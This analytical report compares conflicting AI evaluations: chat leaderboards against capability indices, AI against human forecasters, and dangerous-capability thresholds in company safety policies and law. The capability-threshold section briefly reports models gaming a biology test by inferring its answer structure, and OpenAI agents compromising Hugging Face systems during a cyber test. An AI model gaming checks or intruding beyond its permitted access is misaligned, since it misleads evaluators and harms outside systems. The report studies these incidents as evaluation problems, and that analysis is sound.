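These rules specify the source, the time and the setting, which avoids the kind of argument that broke out over FrontierMath. However, they don't fully match the title, which refers to the "best AI model", while Arena describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat.

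### A different top five

Artificial Analysis, the testing company, ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which leads to a different answer. The index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category | Benchmarks and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, office software (5%); GDP.pdf, professional documents (5%) |
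| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt, physics problems (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge and avoiding false answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, academic questions (10%) |

Five of these benchmarks, which make up 60% of the weight, require the model to work as an agent, while Arena's text leaderboard mostly reflects ordinary conversation. In November 2025, Arena classed about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert level.

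The next table compares Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026 with the scores in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* from the same month, counting each model once.

| Place | Arena, text | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,520 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon, 1,512 | Gemini 4 Neon, 61 (probably) |
| 4 | Muse Wonder, 1,512 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 (probably) |
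| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,507 | Claude Opus 5.5, 59 (probably) |

The last three names in the right-hand column are inferences. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task, which matches the costs listed beside the scores of 61 and 60. An earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis placed Opus 5.5 close behind Carbon.

Google therefore has the top model on Arena and Anthropic the top model on the index. Claude Fable 5.2 is only eighth on Arena, but at 1,502 points it would win about 46% of votes against the leader. The two rankings differ more on other models. Muse Wonder is fourth on Arena, while a related Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, scores only 50 on the index. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The model joined Arena's text leaderboard in September, but no OpenAI model is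 in the top 15 there.

Both rankings can be right. A visitor to Arena can judge whether an answer is clear and pleasant to read, but may not notice a subtle mistake and rarely sees the model finish a day's work. The index measures whether models complete difficult tasks, but gives little indication of which one people would enjoy talking to. Preferences still affect it somewhat, because language models determine part of the AA-Briefcase score by comparing two pieces of work on analysis and presentation.

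Small gaps on the index may also be due to chance. Leaving out AA-Briefcase, the number of questions implies a standard error of roughly 1.5 points for a model that scores about 60% on every part. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is about the smallest we could distinguish from chance. The order of the next three models is uncertain.

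The choice of ranking affects how people judge a company. In September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that some in the industry doubted Google could catch up. Google's best model on the index, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth, and Meta's AI chief had mocked Google after Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overtook all of Google's models. On Arena's November leaderboard, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 both have a rating of 1,498.

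Index scores can also change even when the models don't, because Artificial Analysis regularly replaces its benchmarks. Version 4.0 lowered the top score from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 63. On version 4.3, it gave the same model 51, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 53. The top score would therefore have reached a 60-point milestone in August, fallen below it on version 4.3, and reached it again in November on version 5.0.1.

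## AI against human forecasters: two contests in one summer

Unlike the preferences of Arena's voters, forecasts can be checked against what happens, but two contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus still gave different impressions of AI in the summer of 2026. AI programs (bots) took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which people can also enter. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* and the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (both 2026). The other contest, FutureEval, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes as not statistically significant.

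### Scoring one forecast

Suppose the question is whether a rocket will launch by Friday. A bot gives it a 90% chance, one person says 80%, and another says 60%. Metaculus compares the probabilities that the forecasters gave to the actual outcome. Against a single opponent, a forecaster's score is

100 × ln(own probability / opponent's probability).

In a larger field, the peer score is the average of these scores against all the other entrants.

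| Entrant | Forecast | Peer score if it launches | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 90% | +26.2 | −104.0 |
| First person | 80% | +8.5 | 0.0 |
| Second person | 60% | −34.7 | +104.0 |

The scores in each column add up to zero. The bot gains a little by being confident and right, but would lose a lot if it were wrong. The Cup ranks entrants by total points, which are presumably peer scores.

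FutureEval uses the same formula with only two entrants, a team of bots and a team of professionals, whom Metaculus calls Pros. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots' median is 70% and the Pros' is 80%, the bots score −13.4 if the rocket launches and +40.5 if it doesn't. If the true chance of a launch is 80%, the bots lose 2.6 points on average.

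This helps explain an odd result from the spring round. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but led by only 1.25 points on average, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

### How the contests differed

The FutureEval column below combines the summer result with the procedure from the spring round.

| | Metaculus Cup | FutureEval |
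|---|---|---|
| People | Anyone who enters | Ten Pros chosen mainly for their records |
| Bots | Any that enter | Ten best, chosen on separate questions |
| Pooling | None | One forecast per team |
| Questions | A new batch each week | 99 answered by both teams in spring |
| Time and updates | Forecasters can revise until a question closes | Pros had three days, bots the last 1.5 hours |
| Summer result | Bots first and second | Pros ahead by 0.26 points |

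Some of the same bots entered both contests, so the choice of bots doesn't explain the different verdicts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the Cup's standings on 20 August, when the bot laertes led with 661 points and manticAI was fifth with 533. Both had been on FutureEval's bot team in the spring.

The Cup's format makes a win for AI more likely in several ways. Only one of the bots has to come first, and the winner may have been lucky as well as skilled. A ranking by total points rewards answering every question, which is easier for a program than for a person with limited time. A contest that scores forecasts over a question's whole lifetime, as the ordinary peer score does, also rewards fast updates. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says its bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the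 Pope's travel plans.

Luck can help people too, and with many human entrants, they have many chances to win. Two bots at the top are therefore good evidence that AI can compete with strong human forecasters, but weaker evidence that AI is better. On 20 August laertes led the person in second place by only 40 points, and a single question can change a gap by more than that. In the rocket example, the bot gains 61 points on the second person if the launch goes ahead.

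FutureEval reduces this kind of luck by choosing its bot team using questions that the Pros don't answer. The result also depends on whether forecasters are pooled into teams. In the summer round the teams were almost level, but when Wilson ranked everyone individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Combining forecasts probably helped the bots more than the Pros. The Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already reflected some of the group's knowledge. Combining forecasts from separately built bots may cancel out more errors. The individual ranking also penalises missed questions. In the spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, about the same as the Pros in fourth to sixth place, but it ranked 15th on total points.

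Team size also matters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round would have lost to the Pros by 12.08 points per question, because the weaker bots made the combined forecast less accurate. Wilson's near-tie came from a small team of selected bots, so it does not apply to AI forecasters in general.

### How firm is the tie?

The Pros' lead of 0.26 points is about what a forecaster gains by saying 70.2% instead of 70% for an event that happens. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, far larger than the lead. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 6.5 points in the Pros' favour to 6 in the bots'. The summer result can't rule out that the bots trail by 2.6 points, which is what a forecaster loses on average by saying 70% whenever the true chance is 80%.

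The summer result is less precise than the spring one, whose interval ran from 4.87 points in the Pros' favour to 2.37 points in the bots' favour. Wilson found no significant change between the two rounds.

There is much stronger evidence that bots have improved since 2025.

| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
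| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The rise of almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the questions and the bots changed between rounds, so the figures don't measure any one system's progress.

The mix of questions may also affect the result. In the spring, the bot team trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numerical ones. The bots might have come out ahead in a contest with more numerical questions, though these samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

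### ForecastBench and its definition of parity

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the rocket launches, a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and one of 70% scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1, so one confident mistake hurts a forecaster's score less than under Metaculus' rule, which has no limit on losses.

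In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14.

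A system reaches parity under this definition when the data fail to show that it is worse. This standard is easier to meet than showing that any difference is small, because a weaker system can pass if the test is too imprecise to detect the gap. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The benchmark has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for such questions. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

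The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in discussion with others. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound because a contest without discussion and updating doesn't measure the best that superforecasters can do.

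A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. The complaint is fair for single models, but less so for Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models. The human baseline in ForecastBench benefits from pooling but not from much discussion, while FutureEval's Pros had both.

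### Copying the market

Another problem is that an AI system can score well on market questions by repeating the current market price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (2026) found that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that only copied the price might therefore pass for a superforecaster on these questions. A high rank on them is not enough to show independent judgment, though this doesn't prove that Cassi's system copies prices.

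Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. Under Metaculus' rule, a forecast of 100% would have earned about 8 points more than one of 92%, but the loss would have been infinite without a cut. One such success is therefore weak evidence that the extra confidence was justified.

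ForecastBench's published index can also change without any change in accuracy. *The Copier Line* reports that the superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted score had not changed since July 2024, yet their index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used to scale it had risen. A milestone set at a fixed number on that index would become easier or harder to reach as the reference value changed.

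### Which claims the results support

"AI matches the best human forecasters" could mean several things.

| Claim | Metaculus Cup | FutureEval | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked bot finished above every person | Yes | No, four Pros finished higher | Does not rank people individually |
| A team of top bots matches a team of top people | Not tested | Plausible, but uncertain by about 6 points | Not tested |
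| One AI system matches the pooled forecast of top people | Not tested | Uncertain, the top bot was 4.51 points behind in spring | Plausible, using forecasts from 2024 |
| AI is reliably better than the best people | Not established | Not established | Not established |

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. The evidence reasonably supports "equal", especially with Wilson's result, which came out 12 days later, but "beat" depends mostly on the Cup's ranking. Alexander also limits the claim largely to specialised systems and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

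### A test that could decide

A better test would give people and bots the same new questions at the same time, with the same deadline and chance to update their forecasts. It would publish separate results for individuals and teams, since FutureEval shows that the two can lead to different conclusions. The organisers would choose the bots by their results on separate questions. They would also include a simple program that copies the market price, because a forecaster who couldn't beat it would have shown little independent skill.

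The organisers would also have to decide in advance how small a gap counts as a match. Suppose they chose 2 points per question, roughly the difference between forecasting 71.4% and 70% on an event that happens. To show that two equally good teams were within that margin, the confidence interval would have to extend less than 2 points either way. If scores varied as much as in the spring round, this would take about 325 questions. Based on the summer round's wider interval, it would take about ten times as many questions as that round had.

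The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026, which would give it a more recent baseline. Good Judgment wants a contest that also includes continual updating, longer time horizons and questions from real decision makers, with all forecasts on an open dashboard. The dashboard would need a delay to stop bots from copying the human forecasts. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from bots for this reason.

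The rules should also state whether human forecasters may use AI. De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use it for research. If the contest allows this, a tie would mean that bots can match people who have AI's help, which is harder than matching people without it.

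## Capability thresholds in company safety policies and in law

Some AI companies test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and use the result to decide which safeguards it needs. A misleading score can lead a company to release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out such a policy for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It focuses on severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

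### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI describes two levels of ability in each area. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, and it needs safeguards even during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards strict enough for that level, it must halt development.

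OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The definitions of the levels contain no benchmark scores. A group of senior staff weighs the test results alongside other evidence, such as experts' own tests and known faults in a benchmark, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

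OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI had set the threshold at 30% after surveying 20 experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, below the 7.6% of its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retired the test, partly because some unfinished models had inferred from the name of a software setting that each set contained exactly one correct answer. With that information, guessing would score about 20%, two thirds of the threshold, without any knowledge of biology.

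OpenAI also tries to avoid scores that understate what a model can do. It tests versions of the model that almost never refuse a request, using the best available scaffolds and the highest settings. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later build a better scaffold.

### When SWE-bench counted towards a risk level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels, from Low to Critical, and included a category for models that act on their own. A model could reach Medium in that category by, for example, completing well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase with only basic scaffolding. OpenAI used several tests, including SWE-bench Verified, to track this level.

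The definition of Medium did not include a score, and any fixed score would have been an unreliable threshold, because GPT-4o scored twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on the original SWE-bench. OpenAI also noted that the older GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test, depending on the scaffold.

Confusing Low with Medium would not have blocked a release, because OpenAI's 2023 rules let it deploy models rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI dropped both levels in 2025, saying they had played no practical part in its work. Errors near the High and Critical levels have larger consequences. When OpenAI reported faults in SWE-bench Pro, it warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

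### What each kind of error costs

Suppose a company treats a model as High if it scores at least 50% on a test. If 30% of the test's tasks were impossible to pass, a model able to do 65% of the other tasks would score only 45.5%. The company would then release it without the safeguards a High model needs.

Contamination can cause the opposite error. A model that has the skill to solve 40% of the tasks and remembers the solutions to a third of the others would score 60%. The company would then build safeguards it didn't need, and might delay or restrict a model that people could have used to protect their systems.

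These errors are not equally serious. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing the ability would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once it sees more than a 10% chance that the model has the ability, without waiting for a conclusive benchmark result.

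### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, for use in securing important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic cited a "leap" in the model's ability to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe.

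Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index of skill at exploiting flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI found two reasons the models had looked equal. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models.

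Epoch AI also had to allow for score ceilings. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the tasks in the benchmark, one of the harder ones, could be solved, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that solved 39% of the tasks would get credit for 60%. The overall result changed little as long as the ceiling was at least 50%.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because no suitable benchmark was hard enough to measure further improvement. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. An older model would have produced the May increase if people had used it 3.6 times as much with the same success rate.

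Reports from users differed too. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But the model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, and it raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in this skill was probably a lower rate of false alarms and more accurate judgments about which flaws mattered.

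This weakens Anthropic's claim of a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but it does little to undermine the decision to restrict the model. An attacker has to do both. If older models could already find many flaws, exploiting them was the harder part, and the evidence of a jump is strongest for exploitation.

### What the government tests added

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared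 with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so it could do the task, but its success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. However, the model's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher token limit would probably have raised them.

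AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, AISI later recorded the April version completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI probably ran its first tests on the early version. If so, those tests understated the ability of the model that Anthropic's partners received.

Other developers soon reached part of the same milestone. UK AISI and its US counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the model's weights, had released it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, although it averaged 17 steps, well below the leading US models' 28.5.

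A policy based only on whether a model could finish the simulation would have put Kimi K3 in the same class as Mythos Preview. But on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any flaw, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, which was still unreleased, had reached the Critical level. The company acted before settling the question, which is consistent with the cost calculation above. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

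OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the precautions involved a two-week pause in some training and a longer delay to the largest planned training run. Monitoring added about 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI was responding both to the possible Critical rating and to a separate incident in which its agents had compromised systems at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

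OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by using another it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. On that version, Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

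OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, without offering any ideas. It succeeded against both. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, reached a more limited conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Seven failures are only weak evidence that Astra can't solve such challenges, because a model with a true success rate of up to about 35% could plausibly fail all seven.

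The two sets of tests also differed in their conditions. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The organisations may have meant different things by "hardened".

Even if both sets of results are right, the rating required judgment. OpenAI described successful expert tests on two products, but the first condition refers to "many" systems, so someone could reasonably have called the evidence incomplete. The higher rating was still the safer choice because of the harm that could result from missing such an ability.

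The threshold's wording had also changed. In 2023, the first condition required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". Astra failed 140 of Irregular's challenges, so it would almost certainly have missed that condition, but it might still have qualified under the second, which stayed the same. As with benchmarks, anyone comparing risk ratings over time needs to know which version of the rules the company used.

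OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

### DeepSeek V4: two months behind or eight

Government evaluators can also disagree with a developer about how its model compares with others. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

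CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a fault in how it ran the model is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of benchmarks explains much more of it. The first row below averages CAISI's scores on six of its nine benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, two science tests and three mathematics tests.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 87.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |
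| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 matches Opus 4.6 on the first six benchmarks, much as DeepSeek reported, but falls behind on the other three, which DeepSeek's report did not include. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make the model look weak.

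DeepSeek may have tuned its model for popular public tests, or the model may be worse at the abilities that the other three tests require. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, which fits the first explanation. But CAISI built its cybersecurity test from challenges on an existing university platform, so secrecy does not fully explain the gap. CAISI also used its own scaffold and token limits, and it acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

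To turn the nine scores into one measure, CAISI used a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On the published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scores 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

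The gap between the models also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, so one cybersecurity benchmark counted as much as three mathematics tests together. DeepSeek V4 trails Opus 4.6 by less than 5 points in a simple average of the nine scores, but by almost 8 when each subject area has equal weight. CAISI also had to estimate DeepSeek V4's cybersecurity score from part of that benchmark.

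Such comparisons could affect OpenAI's safeguards, because its framework allows it to relax them if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has released. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stricter than the rival's. The rival's own scores on selected benchmarks would be weak evidence of its model's capability.

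### What EU and California law require

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can change this threshold.

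A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, despite meeting the threshold, because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, number of users and results on benchmarks and evaluations. After six months, a company with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

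Counting the operations used to train a model avoids arguments over prompts and graders, but the count is only a rough guide to ability. A different harness and reasoning setting can greatly raise a model's score without further training, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define their own risk levels in terms of what their models can do, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They must use up-to-date testing methods and try to elicit their models' capabilities as fully as a realistic attacker could. Benchmark scores can help a company show that a new model is no riskier than an earlier one, but the code doesn't specify which benchmarks to use.

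California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

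| Rules | What brings a model under them | Required benchmark | Who or what settles conflicting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A plausible chance of reaching High or Critical | None | The company's leaders, after advice from senior staff |
| EU AI Act | Training computation or a Commission decision | None | The Commission, with no set method for weighing scores |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk, if the company has signed | None | No set method |
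| SB 53 | Training computation, with more duties for large companies | None | No set method |

If a company and an outside evaluator publish different scores, SB 53 does not determine which is correct. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that honestly reported its own lower score might therefore comply with the law even if the evaluator's higher score was a better measure of the danger.

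OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. It still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

### Who decides whether AGI has arrived

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on a much broader milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition too vague to settle a commercial dispute.

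A 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a narrow product, or build a very capable system and earn much less.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The agreement would have settled who decided whether AGI had been reached, but the announcement did not name a benchmark for the panel to use.

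On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Under the published terms, neither the payments nor the licence depends on anyone verifying AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, but this is an inference, because OpenAI's announcement did not mention AGI or the panel.

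## How to choose a reference source or reconcile several

The eight disputes in this table began at different steps between a benchmark's questions and the final verdict.

| Case | What produced the disagreement | Size | Did the ranking change? | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-65B | Scoring program | 15 points | Yes | Yes, by running two programs on one model |
| FrontierMath, o3 | Computation, scaffold and a changed model, then the answer key | 15 points for o3, up to 37 on the new version | Little | Partly, but not the number of errors |
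| CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 | Scaffold, then grader | 36 points, then 18 | Yes | The direction, but not the size |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests and contamination | 24 points between tests and maintainers | Unknown | Yes, reviewers flagged unfair tests in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI, o3 | Changed model and computation, then a new version | 35 points, then 50 | Yes, later, between harnesses | Mostly, ARC Prize had announced version 2 |
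| Arena, Llama 4 | Two versions of the model | Second place or far lower | Yes | Yes, Meta called its version experimental |
| Metaculus contests | Format and human baseline | First place or 0.26 points behind | Yes | Yes, from the rules |
| DeepSeek V4 | Choice and weighting of benchmarks | Two months behind or eight | From level to behind | Partly |

The ranking changed mostly when the disputed step affected some models more than others. Correcting FrontierMath's answer key raised every score and left the order much the same. But a scoring program, a scaffold or a choice of benchmarks can suit one model better than another, and the order did change in the MMLU, CORE-Bench and DeepSeek cases. Grading faults can also affect models unequally. CORE-Bench's strict grader took points mostly from the strong agents, so they looked closer to the weak ones than they were.

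In three of the cases, two scores listed under one model name came partly or wholly from different models. The easiest check is to ask exactly which model produced each score.

The developer's figure was usually higher, but the lower figure wasn't always more accurate, and always trusting the outside evaluator would have been a mistake in two cases. LLaMA-65B's 48.8% on MMLU came from an independent leaderboard with a scoring fault, and the 42% that understated Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench came from the benchmark's own maintainers.

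These cases probably overstate how often sources conflict, since disputes attract more attention than agreement. When Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond scores with those of eight companies, it found no significant gap.

### Matching the source to the claim

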